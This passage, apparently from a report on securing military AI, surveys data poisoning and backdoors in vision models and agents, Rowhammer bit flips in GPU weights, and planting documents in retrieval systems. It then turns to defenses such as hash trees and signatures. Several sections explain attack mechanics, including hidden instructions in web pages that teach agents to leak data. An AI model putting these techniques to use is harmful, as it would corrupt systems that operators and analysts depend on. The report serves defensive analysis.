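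The clean data usually had to resemble the poison closely for the effect to occur. In the number experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero. Other attacks respond differently, and *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports one that defenders can weaken with enough trusted clean data. Clarke and colleagues tested only the digit network and two small fine-tuned language models, so it is not known whether the effect occurs when a large model trains from scratch.

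A force that buys labeled footage from several suppliers may miss a backdoor if it tests a model trained on only one supplier's batch, because some backdoors form only after that batch is combined with similar footage from elsewhere. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that harmful training data can also pass safety screening.

### Poisoned training for AI agents

Developers often train agents on recordings of another agent at work. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned this process at several points, usually to make the trained agent send a user's private information to an outside server.

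In one test, researchers added poisoned recordings directly to the roughly 4,000 used to train a customer service agent. With 40 poisoned recordings the attack never worked, with 80 it worked 1% of the time, and with 100 it worked 97% of the time. An attacker who slightly underestimates the amount needed may therefore achieve nothing and have no way of finding out. In another test, the developer started from a model that already had a backdoor and fine-tuned it on thousands of clean examples, but the attack still worked more than 90% of the time.

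The researchers also found a way to poison the data without access to it. Developers may send a capable agent to browse websites and use software tools, then train a cheaper agent on the recordings. The researchers hid instructions in the pages and tool outputs that the first agent would see. When it followed them, the recording showed an agent leaking data, and the cheaper agent learned to do the same. With 5% of the recordings affected, the hidden instructions worked on a customer service agent every time, up from 17% before the poisoned training. With 2.3% affected, they worked on a web-browsing agent 92% of the time, up from 41%.

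The customer service agent completed 44% of its tasks after fine-tuning, up from 23% before, so a developer who looked only at performance would have approved of the new data. Four AI screening tools mostly failed to recognize the poisoned recordings. The most successful one found 69% of those from the web test, but it would still have missed more than the 225 poisoned recordings at which a backdoor first appeared in the earlier tests.

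Ordinary-looking triggers were easier to teach, as in the work by Hu and colleagues. When 5% of the web data was poisoned, a trigger that resembled normal page text worked 98% of the time, while a random string of similar length worked 8% of the time. Defenders who search only for strange strings would miss the more effective trigger.

### Models that recognize military targets

Researchers have mainly studied backdoors in vision models that give one label to a whole picture, and have turned to object detection more recently, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025). Labeling a whole picture is easier than finding vehicles in cluttered scenes, as Project Maven's software has to do.

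*Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) tested poisoning on MSTAR, a public set of radar images created by US military research agencies. The images show tanks, armored personnel carriers and other targets, and the researchers trained a model to tell eight types of target apart. They then altered the training images so that something other than the vehicle indicated the target type. In one version, a single pixel indicated the type. The other version also left the vehicle in the center of the image unchanged.

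| Training images | Accuracy on images altered in the same way | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Does not apply | 99.05% |
| Clue in one pixel | 99.3% | 92.68% |
| Second alteration | 99.86% | 82.18% |

A developer whose test images came from the same altered source would see more than 99% accuracy and assume that the model worked. Clean test images would show that it had relied on the clue, because its errors on them rose from about one in 100 to more than one in six after the second alteration. The experiment measured a loss of ordinary accuracy, so it supports the claim that poisoned data can damage a radar model but provides little evidence about whether a hidden trigger could make the model miss one particular tank.

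Radar models may be especially easy to mislead with poisoned training data because, as *SRAW-Attack* (2026) explains, they rely partly on the background around a target. The paper's attack alters the images given to a trained model, not the training data, but a model that already uses the background could probably learn a false clue there too.

Researchers have also planted backdoors in models for overhead imagery. The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes tests on satellite image classifiers. It also covers the method in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022), which makes the trigger hard to see by blending it into the image, and illustrates it on pictures of Zurich. These were civilian scenes. A trigger blended into a whole image also can't be painted on a roof, so the attacker would need to edit both the training data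 and the new image after the satellite had taken it. An attacker who could edit incoming images could remove a tank from them without using a backdoor.

Physical triggers are more realistic. Besides the Post-it note in *BadNets*, the 2022 survey describes an experiment in which a sticker made a model read a stop sign as a speed limit of 100 kilometers per hour. But drivers see road signs from the front and at fairly short range, while a drone may see a tank from any side, through rain or smoke, with mud over the paint.

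A trigger could fail simply because the camera is too far away. A painted square half a meter wide is 25 pixels across in drone video where each pixel covers 2 centimeters of ground. In a satellite image where each pixel covers 30 centimeters, the same square is less than two pixels across and may look like a hatch or a shadow.

Video creates another difficulty for the attacker. Suppose that a trigger hides a vehicle in 98% of frames, and that success in one frame is independent of success in the next. The chance that the vehicle stays hidden for 50 frames is

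0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

so the model would detect it at least once 64% of the time. Neighboring frames are usually alike, which improves the attacker's chances, and an analyst may ignore a box that flickers on the screen only once. Even so, a success rate measured on single pictures can greatly overstate how well a vehicle would hide from a drone that follows it.

To find out whether a trigger still works in the field, researchers would have to poison a realistic amount of a detector's training data and then film the same marked vehicle from many distances and angles and in different weather. They cannot find this out from tests with a digital square in a fixed corner of the image.

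### How much access the experiments assume

The experiments also differ in what they allow the attacker to do.

| Experiment | The attacker's assumed access | Who might have similar access to military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Full control over training | A training contractor, or the publisher of a free model |
| Carlini and colleagues | Can replace pictures in public collections, but not captions | Anyone with a small budget, if developers use those collections |
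| Souly and colleagues | Can place documents with any content in the training set | An intruder or insider who can add files to a data store |
| Hu and colleagues | Can add up to 0.1% of the text, without knowing anything about the model | An organization able to publish on a huge scale |
| Clarke and colleagues | Supplies poisoned examples that someone else mixes with similar clean ones | A data supplier |
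| Boisvert and colleagues, hidden instructions | Controls some of the pages or tools that an agent uses | The owner of a website or software tool |

Attackers with full control can create the strongest backdoors, but few enemies would have that control over a classified program. Being able to change labels also helps an attacker greatly, since poisoned images with correct labels often fail. A single dishonest labeler at a contractor may therefore be a more realistic threat than an outside hacker. If that person mislabeled 100 of a model's 10,000 training images, 1% of the data would be poisoned, well below the 5% to 20% common in laboratory tests. Whether so few images would be enough depends on the model, the trigger and how much the images vary.

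### Deceiving sensors to shape the training data

An enemy may be able to poison training data without accessing a computer, by controlling what the sensors record. In the closest experiment, Boisvert and colleagues changed only what a data-collecting agent saw. An army that retrains its models on battlefield video also collects data from surroundings that its enemy partly controls. The comparison is loose, because an agent, unlike a camera, can follow written instructions.

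The effect of a decoy depends on how people label it. If an enemy puts out inflatable tanks and the army's labelers mistake them for real ones, the next model learns that the unnaturally smooth sides of an inflatable are typical of tanks. It may become better at finding decoys than real vehicles, and the enemy has obtained false labels without corrupting anyone.

Labeling the inflatables correctly as decoys could also help the enemy. A good decoy looks almost exactly like a tank, so a model can use any consistent difference to tell them apart. If all the decoys have the same stripe, the model may learn that a stripe means "decoy," even though every label in the training data is correct. The enemy could then paint stripes on real tanks. This kind of poisoning usually fails because the model can already predict the label from the object's shape. With decoys, the shapes are nearly identical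 and only the stripe differs, much as only the name differed in the number lists of Clarke and colleagues. This is an inference from experiments on other tasks and would need to be tested with real vehicles and decoys.

An enemy could easily produce a lot of footage. In Ukraine's Avengers collection of 5 million labeled frames, 0.1% is 5,000 frames, and a drone that circles a decoy for three minutes at 30 frames per second records 5,400. But these frames would be nearly identical, and developers would probably keep only a few. Hu and colleagues varied the subject and style of their poisoned documents so that the backdoor would work in new situations. The enemy would likewise have to show its decoys in many places and from many sides.

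An enemy using decoys to poison training data would not know which recordings the army keeps, how the labelers describe them or when the next model will be ready. But decoys are worth using just to draw fire, so they may contaminate training data even if nobody planned it. In the Chinese exercise at Zhurihe, decoys fooled AI-assisted targeting. If the losing side later trained a model on its recordings without correcting the labels, the same decoys would mislead that model too. A hash check would not reveal the problem, just as it would not reveal any other honest labeling error.

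## Experiments on tampering with running systems

An enemy who cannot influence a model's training can still attack the model while it runs. Researchers have changed weights in a graphics card's memory, planted documents for a language model to find, and altered the software that delivers a model's answers. They mostly used commercial hardware and public models, so their results apply to a military system only if it has a similar design.

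### Flipping bits in memory

A running model keeps its weights in memory chips, which hold each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny cell, with the cells arranged in rows. If a program reads one row many thousands of times in quick succession, charge can leak from cells in nearby rows, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to produce it in the memory of a separate graphics card, the kind of processor that runs most AI models.

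The damage from one flipped bit depends on where it falls. Many models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent *e* and ten for a fraction *f*. An ordinary positive weight has the value

2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024).

For a weight of 0.5, *e* is 14 (01110 in binary) and *f* is 0. Changing the first exponent bit from 0 to 1 gives 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes

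2^(30 − 15) = 32,768.

The model multiplies its inputs by this weight, so a single number 65,536 times too large can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Flipping the last bit of the fraction would change 0.5 only to about 0.5005. Every weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in the first exponent bit, so an attacker has many targets.

GPUHammer tested an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, and found eight bits it could flip. The attacking program and another user's image classifier took turns running on the card. The attack needed only an ordinary user's permissions, but the card's error correction had to be off. The program located an unstable bit in its own memory, then released that memory so that the classifier's weights would be placed there.

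Flipping the first exponent bit of a weight cut the accuracy of one classifier, ResNet50, from 80.26% to 0.02%. Flips in the fraction left it at 80.24% or higher. The researchers tried 50 placements per model, which took about half an hour, and reported the worst result. Across five models, an average of eight placements was enough to destroy more than 99% of the original accuracy. The attack did much less to models with 32-bit weights, because none of the eight bits it could flip lined up with the first exponent bit. The researchers found no flips on an A100, a data center card.

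Small onboard models may be less exposed to this kind of collapse. Smith and Ingram (2025) explain in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a review for Sandia National Laboratories, that developers often compress models for small devices by storing each weight as an 8-bit whole number. Flipping one bit shifts such a number by at most half of its range, so it cannot make the weight thousands of times larger. Several flips could still do serious damage.

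### Error correction and its limits

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores check bits alongside the data. Turning it on stopped the GPUHammer attack, but it made AI programs 3% to 10% slower and used about 6.5% of the memory, so many systems leave it off. Nvidia recommended it as the main defense.

In 2026 a team from the same university showed that ECC was not enough on the same card. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to strike the chosen rows much more often. With ECC off, the number of flips per gigabyte rose from 16 to about 114,000. At that rate, two or three flips sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes, the unit that ECC checks:

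| Wrong bits in 16 bytes | Response of ECC | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One | Repairs the bit | Programs keep running, and an error counter goes up |
| Two | Detects the error but cannot repair it | All programs on the card stop within about 10 milliseconds, and the card needs a reset |
| Three | Can mistake them for a single error and flip a fourth bit | Programs keep running on corrupted data |

With ECC on, the researchers caused 94 errors that crashed the card and one that went undetected. They could crash it about once every 1.02 hours. Restarting a cloud machine takes about 0.3 hours, according to an earlier study they cite, so the card would be unavailable for

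0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 22.7%

of the time. The same errors also let an ordinary program take over the computer that housed the card, after about four days of preparation. An intruder with that much control could copy the weights or replace them. The tests with ECC on looked at crashes and takeovers, so they do not show how accurate an affected model would be.

GPUThor worked on four workstation cards of one generation. It caused no bit flips on several others, including the L4 and L40 and a card with the stacked memory common in data centers. The team rented three of the four vulnerable cards from a cloud company that did not let customers turn on ECC. Nvidia issued a security notice on August 21, and the exploit code was due for release on November 15, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. In its summary of the notice, OSG (2026),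 a network of research computing centers, advises combining ECC with controls that limit which parts of the host's memory the card can reach.

The attacker has to run a program on the card. In a shared commercial cloud, any paying customer might be able to do this. A closed military server is harder to reach, so the attacker would need an insider, a stolen account or malicious code hidden in a downloaded file. An attacker with that access may have easier ways to do harm.

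### Backdoors made from bit flips

Bit flips can also plant a backdoor in a model instead of wrecking it. Some researchers have done this with a single flip. *TFL* (2026) describes a targeted attack on large language models that uses at most 50 flips. Many such attacks have only been simulated, and *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) separates these from attacks on real memory. The difference matters because a simulation can change any bit, while a real chip has unstable bits only in certain places, and flipping the right one may also flip others nearby.

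*ROBBIN* (2026) points out that the memory locations where bits can be flipped vary greatly from chip to chip, so a backdoor that works on one device may fail on another. To make a whole fleet of drones overlook a marked vehicle, an attacker would probably have to study the memory in every drone. Replacing the weights file on the update server would be much simpler. Bit flips seem better suited to a single valuable server that the attacker can already use.

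### Planting documents for a model to find

Many language models look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The system turns the question and every stored document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then gives the model the question along with the documents whose numbers are most similar to the question's. This keeps answers up to date without retraining, but anyone who can add documents to the store can influence the answers.

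In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured how few texts an attacker must plant to make a model give a false answer. They wrote one part of each text to resemble the question closely enough for the system to retrieve it, and another part to lead the model to the false answer. They added five texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The attack worked without reading the collection or querying the model, but it required the attacker to know the question in advance and be able to add texts.

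Five texts among 2.68 million are about 0.0002% of the collection, but the share hardly matters because the model is given only the few texts that rank highest. If a system retrieves five documents and the attacker wrote all five, the model gets no other text on the subject.

The models in that test, such as GPT-4, are now old, and developers have since built defenses. Some flag groups of suspiciously similar documents. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) got around these in *Divide and Doubt* by writing each planted text in a different style and using one to cast doubt on the evidence for the true answer. They tested three open models, each without protection and with eight defenses. Their attack matched or beat earlier ones in most combinations, and its advantage was largest against defenses that detect similar or conflicting texts.

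*InceptionRAG* (2026) splits a false conclusion across documents that each look unrelated to the question. The model reaches the conclusion only by combining them, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time may find nothing suspicious. The attack can fail when clear, genuine documents on the same subject outweigh the hints.

Measuring how well a defense works is also hard. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without planted texts and each defense. The defenses stopped some attacks but also produced the attacker's answer in unexpected places. Their ranking changed with the definition of success, for instance whether a model only mentioned the false answer or endorsed it. A buyer who compares products only by attack success rate could therefore choose the wrong one.

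### A poisoned intelligence summary

Suppose several allied armies share a database of 2 million reports, and a language model uses it to write a summary every morning. One standing question is whether a certain bridge can carry tanks. An engineer has reported that it cannot. An enemy who has stolen a liaison officer's account uploads four false reports. Three of them, a patrol log, a driver's note and a translated message from a resident, describe heavy vehicles on the bridge. The fourth is a memo suggesting that the engineer inspected a different bridge. If the system retrieves all five reports, the model may write that the bridge can carry tanks and cite what look like independent sources.

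The enemy can predict the questions because a daily summary uses the same ones each time. It does not need permission to change or delete anything, and it may not need an account if the store automatically copies reports from the open web.

A false summary can also outlast the documents behind it. Deleting the four reports corrects the next answer, but if staff save each summary in the same store, the model may later retrieve a false one as a further source. The databases behind the Belgrade embassy bombing repeated one another's error in much the same way.

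The experiments probably overstate the danger to a careful intelligence staff, because they used general-knowledge questions with short answers and nobody checked the sources before scoring the result. An analyst can open the cited reports, ask where they came from and compare them with satellite images. But analysts under time pressure use summaries to avoid reading the reports. The US intelligence community evidently takes the threat seriously, since its research agency, IARPA, helped fund *CamoDocs* (2026), a study of planted documents disguised to escape detection.

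### Flaws in the software around a model

Serving software loads a model's weights, passes the model images or questions and returns the results. An intruder who controls this software can copy the weights, load a different model or change the results before they reach the user. On August 19, 2026, the Canadian Cyber Centre warned in *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) of vulnerabilities in Triton Inference Server, a widely used Nvidia program for running models. The Centre urged administrators to update but did not describe what an attacker could do. Updating can be slow on a military network, and impossible during a freeze like the one after the Cloud One breach.

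Smith and Ingram collect several better-described cases. A component of LangChain, which connects language models to other software, was meant to do arithmetic but could run an attacker's code. In late 2022, someone published a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a common tool for building models. The standard installer installed the malicious package instead of the real one, and it sent user names and private files to the attacker. Another tool, Keras, added a safe mode for loading models but still accepted older files that could run hidden code, so installing the latest version did not fully solve the problem.

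An attacker can also change a model's answers without exploiting a flaw or touching the weights. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, altered the script that formats a model's inputs and outputs and a settings file that the script reads. Both kinds of file often accompany a model. Each altered file looked harmless alone, but when the right pair were used together, the script changed the model's finished answer, for example by adding text. The researchers tested this on 15 language and image models. Checking the weights against a hash would not detect the attack, because the weights are unchanged. However, the attacker has to persuade someone to install both files.

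Changing one number in a vehicle detector's settings file could have a similar effect. The model gives each detection a confidence score, and the software usually displays only detections above a threshold. If an intruder raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, a tank with a score of 0.62 disappears from the analyst's screen. Lowering it to 0.1 might hide the same tank among hundreds of false detections. Smith and Ingram list floods of false positives among attackers' aims, and argue that people who have already broken into a network will often find such tampering more practical than mathematical attacks on a model. That seems right for an intruder with permission to edit settings, though getting that permission may be the hard part.

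Preparing a model for a small device gives attackers another opportunity. Smith and Ingram describe experiments in which compressing a model activated hidden behavior that the full version did not show. A force that tests the full model on a server and then sends a compressed one to its drones could miss such a backdoor.

### When the server slows down or disappears

A unit that loses its server can switch to another one if it has a compatible model ready, but the Pentagon's difficulty in replacing Claude suggests that switching may be slow. Otherwise the unit has to rely on people or on a smaller model running on its own equipment. Human analysts could not easily replace a large system. Ukraine's DELTA receives 100,000 video streams in a month, and if each lasted an hour, watching them all live would take more than 400 people a day working eight-hour shifts.

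Whether a small model is a good substitute depends on its accuracy and on how often the large one is unavailable. With invented figures, suppose that a large remote model finds 90% of vehicles and a small onboard model finds 75%. If an attack like GPUThor makes the server unavailable 22.7% of the time, the remote model on its own finds

0.773 × 0.9 ≈ 70%

of the vehicles, which is worse than the small model. A unit that switches to the small model during each outage finds

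0.773 × 0.9 + 0.227 × 0.75 ≈ 87%.

A fallback therefore matters more here than the best server. But the average is too optimistic if the enemy chooses when the outages happen. During an assault timed to coincide with an outage, the unit finds 75% of the vehicles if it has the small model and none if it doesn't.

The calculation also assumes that the small model is already loaded, has recent weights and does the same job. A drone's onboard model may be able to follow a target an operator has picked, but not search a whole region or rank targets. Smith and Ingram say that compression may slightly reduce accuracy, but the loss could be larger in smoke, snow or unfamiliar terrain than on standard test images. To measure the loss for a real unit, testers would have to cut the link without warning during an exercise and run both models on the same footage. They should count missed vehicles and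 false alarms, and record how long the switch took.

A slow server can be nearly as harmful as one that has stopped. A truck moving at 60 kilometers an hour travels 33 meters in two seconds, so a box drawn from a two-second-old frame marks empty road. Delays can also build up. Suppose a server can process 100 frames a second and receives 80. If it is down 22.7% of the time, its average capacity falls to about 77 frames a second, and the backlog grows by almost 10,000 frames an hour. Skipping old frames keeps the picture current but leaves gaps in which a vehicle can pass unseen.

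### How soon operators would notice

The times in this table are estimates based on how each attack works, because the experiments did not include operators trying to detect the attacks.

| Harm | First visible sign | When operators would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Failed server or link | Detections stop | Within seconds |
| Slow server | Late or missing frames | Within minutes, if they compare the video's clock with the current time |
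| Flip in a weight's first exponent bit | Nonsense labels | Within minutes |
| Repeated memory crashes | The card needs resetting | At once, though they may blame a faulty card |
| Changed settings or scripts | Missing or extra detections | Within minutes for a flood of false alarms, perhaps never for a few missing vehicles |
| Planted documents | A summary conflicts with other evidence | After days, or never |
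| Backdoor from bit flips | None until the trigger appears | Perhaps only after a loss in battle |
| Copied weights | None in the model's output | Perhaps never |

An operator could shorten some of these delays by sending the model, every minute, a few images that it has always labeled correctly. After a flip like the one that ruined ResNet50, the model would mislabel almost all of them. These images would reveal a changed threshold only if some of their scores lay near it, and they would rarely reveal a backdoor.

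A fault is also easier to notice than to identify as an attack. Restarting the server usually restores the correct weights, because the bit flips changed the copy in memory, not the file on disk. But restarting also erases that copy, which may be the best evidence of what happened. Nvidia's notice recommends monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets, which can reveal hammering. However, *GPUThor* found that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and that an undetected three-bit error does not trigger the repair process that would leave a trace.

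To trace a planted document, investigators need to know which texts the model retrieved for each answer, who uploaded them and when. If the system kept only the finished summary, they could find the false statement about the bridge but not the stolen account used to plant it.

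## Checking data before and during training

Investigators can trace a planted document or a poisoned image only if someone kept good records before the attack. In their May 2025 guidance on AI data security, the NSA and its allied agencies recommend ten practices for keeping such records and protecting the data.

| Practice | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and record provenance | A log lists where each record came from and every later change | A reliable source can still make mistakes or have an intruder of its own |
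| Check integrity in storage and transit | Staff compare a file's hash with one computed earlier | Errors already in the file when staff first hashed it |
| Sign data and revisions | Whoever changes the data signs the new version | A dishonest or deceived signer |
| Use trusted infrastructure | Computers check every user and request, and process sensitive data in isolation | False data that an authorized user loads |
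| Classify data and control access | Fewer people can read or change more sensitive data | Insiders with permission |
| Encrypt data | Only people with the key can read it | Poison added before encryption |
| Store data on certified devices | Devices have to meet a federal standard for their encryption | An intruder with a valid account |
| Use privacy-preserving techniques | Developers mask details, add random noise, or train at several sites without pooling the data | Poison at one of the sites |
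| Delete data securely | Staff overwrite a drive or destroy its encryption key before reusing it | Copies elsewhere |
| Repeat risk assessments | Staff regularly look for new weaknesses | Attacks that nobody thought of |

Hashing, signing, provenance records and access control do the most against tampering. Encryption, secure deletion and the privacy techniques mainly keep data secret.

### Hashes and hash trees

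A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash, that is often 32 bytes long. Changing one pixel of an image produces a completely different hash, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A simple checksum, such as the sum of all the pixel values, is weaker because an intruder can brighten one pixel and darken another by the same amount without changing the sum. Checksums are good for detecting damage from a faulty disk, but detecting deliberate changes requires a cryptographic hash.

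The NSA recommends that anyone who publishes a list of web images attach a hash to each one, and that developers discard any download that does not match. This stops an attacker who buys a lapsed domain and swaps the images, but it doesn't help if an image was already poisoned when the publisher added it to the list.

Protecting millions of separate hashes would be awkward. A hash tree combines them into a single one, called the root. Suppose a data store holds eight files. Software first hashes each file, giving H1 to H8. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so that H12 is the hash of H1 and H2 together. It repeats this until only the root is left. If somebody alters file 3, the following hashes change:

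| Level | Hashes | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Root | Root |
| Groups of four | H1234, H5678 | H1234 |
| Pairs | H12, H34, H56, H78 | H34 |
| Single files | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 | H3 |

Altering one file changes four of the 15 hashes. An investigator with the old tree can find that file by starting at the root and following the mismatches down.

An engineer at a forward base might have only file 3 and a copy of the root that a trusted colleague signed. To check the file, the engineer needs just three more hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The check has four steps:

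1. Hash file 3 to get H3.
2. Hash H3 and H4 together to get H34.
3. Hash H12 and H34 together to get H1234.
4. Hash H1234 and H5678 together, and compare the result with the signed root.

If anyone has altered the file, the result will not match the correct root. An attacker who also supplied false neighboring hashes would have to find ones that still produce that root, which a sound hash function makes infeasible.

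Each doubling of the collection adds only one hash to the check. For 5 million files, the size of Ukraine's Avengers collection, an engineer would need 23 neighboring hashes, or 736 bytes if each is 32 bytes long.

### Signatures, logs and permissions

An intruder who can alter a file may also be able to rebuild the tree and replace the stored root. A digital signature on the root prevents this if the signing key is kept elsewhere. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it but cannot create one. NSA recommends signing a dataset when it arrives and having each person who later revises it sign the revision. Organizations called certificate authorities help others verify the signer's identity by vouching for who owns each key.

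Developers should check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, NSA advises them to abort the run and audit the whole database. A force that needs a new model overnight, as the US did for Ukraine in February 2022, would find the delay hard to accept. A hash tree could shorten it by identifying the changed files, so staff could train without them while the audit continued.

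A provenance log records who added or changed what, and when. In an append-only log, people can add entries but not edit old ones. One way to enforce this is to store each entry's hash in the next entry. Suppose entry 1 records that a contractor delivered 500 labeled frames, entry 2 that an analyst corrected one label, and entry 3 that an engineer cropped some images. If someone later rewrites entry 2, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 3.

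An intruder with full control of the log could rewrite entry 3 and everything after it. NSA wants no single party to be able to alter the data unnoticed, so a second organization should keep a copy of the newest hash. If that organization receives the newest hash every night, an intruder can secretly rewrite only the current day's entries.

NSA also recommends storing each lasting change, such as a crop or a flip, as a new entry. Developers can then return to the original, but the store grows quickly. If they kept two altered versions of each frame in a set of 5 million, the total would reach 15 million. NSA accepts that owners may have to delete old material.

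A log is most useful after an intrusion, because it lets a force recheck only the records that the stolen accounts touched, as in the hypothetical eight-month intrusion described earlier. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes a civilian case where such a log was missing. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of 5 billion images. Nobody could list all the image generators that developers had built from it.

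Access control limits what an intruder can do with one stolen account. A labeler might have permission to add a label but not to replace a frame or approve their own work. The training software needs to read data but not change it. With these limits, an intruder would need at least two accounts to get a false label into the training set. An intruder on the control plane could grant the missing permissions, which is a good reason to keep signing keys outside the cloud that holds the data.

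### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that data hasn't changed since the key's holder signed it, but not that the data was true or free of poison at that time. The NSA similarly says that content credentials, which are signed records of a photo's or video's origin and edits, give context but cannot establish that the content is true. The CIA could have signed the outdated address of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and every later signature check would have succeeded.

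A dishonest or deceived signer can approve a poisoned dataset. Requiring a second signature helps only if the second person examines the data independently, rather than signing because a colleague already has.

A thief with the signing key can produce altered data that appears to come from the key's owner. Once the owner discovers the theft, others can stop accepting the key, but they also have to decide which old signatures to trust. Suppose the thief copied the key on June 10 and the owner found out on August 20. The dates on signatures are unreliable because the thief could have backdated a forgery to May. If a second organization received the log's newest hash on June 9, this thief can't have forged anything in the log by then, and only later additions need another check. Without an outside copy of the hash, the owner has to recheck everything the key ever signed.

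A corrupt labeling contractor can insert false labels without the signing key, because the labels arrive before the force signs the dataset. The hashes then match, the signature is valid, and the log correctly lists the contractor as the source. If the force later becomes suspicious, it can use the log to identify which batches to remove. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that labels also depend on the labelers' instructions, who the labelers were and how the contractor settled disagreements, so a good log should include these too.

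NSA suggests that buyers require suppliers to certify that their data contains no "known compromised data." The word "known" makes this a weak promise, because a supplier that never checked for poisoned data can honestly make it.

A developer can sign a statement that a model's weights came from a particular dataset, but Cesarano and Monperrus explain that a hash cannot confirm it. Training twice on the same data generally gives slightly different weights, so an inspector cannot retrain the model and compare hashes. Current record formats are also poorly suited to models with several sources in different organizations. A Ukrainian drone model, for example, might combine public weights, classified footage and a contractor's labels. Without a reliable record of all three, a buyer has to rely more on inspecting the finished model.

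### Weaknesses in current cryptography

Signatures also depend on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which are meant to resist quantum computers.

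The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. They named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the signatures on any military dataset are at risk. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their previous schedules.

Three days before the announcement, NSA urged the owners of national security systems to speed up the same change immediately. In a separate statement, NSA and two other agencies wrote that the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat." In its technical guidance, NSA tells operators to remove several methods that were never approved for these systems, but does not call any of them broken, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. NSA's advice is a good reason to replace old signatures, but not to treat existing ones as worthless.

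An enemy can collect encrypted messages now and read them years later, and NSA says adversaries are already doing so. By contrast, forging a signature is useful only while somebody still accepts that kind of signature. But military datasets can last a long time. If a force signs a dataset in 2026 and retrains a model on it in 2036, someone who has learned to forge the signature by then could substitute a poisoned version that appears to date from 2026.

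The owner can prevent this by signing again with a post-quantum method before forgery becomes possible. Staff would first check the files against the old root, in case someone has already changed them. One new signature on the root then covers the entire collection. If the hash function became unsafe, they would have to rehash every file with a different function. Neither the companies nor the agencies have disclosed whether the weaknesses concern hashes, signatures or something else.

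Equipment is harder to fix than datasets. Many devices check software using a key or program fixed in their hardware, called a root of trust, before accepting it. NSA warns that the cryptography in such hardware can be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A drone that checks new weights this way might remain vulnerable to forged updates for as long as it is in service, and replacing the part could be the only remedy. NSA therefore wants buyers to choose quantum-resistant signatures from the start and leave enough memory and processing power for later changes.

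New US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. For existing federal systems, Otto gives a deadline of 2030 for the whole transition, while Matishak and Martin report a final deadline of 2035, with signatures on the most important systems due by 2031. Eight companies support a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which share the Pentagon's cloud contract.

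Post-quantum methods can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack found with AI in July. The attack significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method that no production system used. In November the company published a quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of NIST's signature standards. Otto linked NSA's warning to this research, but the companies later said the weaknesses they had reported were unrelated to it.

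The November attack has no practical use at present. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that it does not break this family of methods. Outside cryptographers estimated in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. They expect others to improve it, but it is uncertain whether improvements would ever threaten the standards. They advise continuing the transition, choosing the highest security level a system can support, combining methods based on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace.

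For a dataset, this could mean putting two signatures on the root and using software that accepts the data only if both are valid. A forger would have to break both signature methods. The second signature adds little work because the signer signs only a short hash. NSA had already recommended quantum-resistant signatures for AI data in May 2025, so a force that followed this advice should have little to re-sign.

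### Filtering suspicious examples

Signatures cannot detect data that was bad from the beginning, so developers also examine the data itself. NSA recommends removing unusual examples before every round of training or fine-tuning. A typical filter describes each image with a list of numbers, groups the images by label and flags those far from the rest of their group, which would probably include a bus labeled "tank".

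A filter for unusual data would also flag rare but genuine examples, such as the first images of tanks in snow or with their turrets blown off, which a model needs in order to improve. Carefully made poisoned data may look ordinary, like the technical prose and lists of numbers in the earlier experiments, so a filter for unusual text would find little of it.

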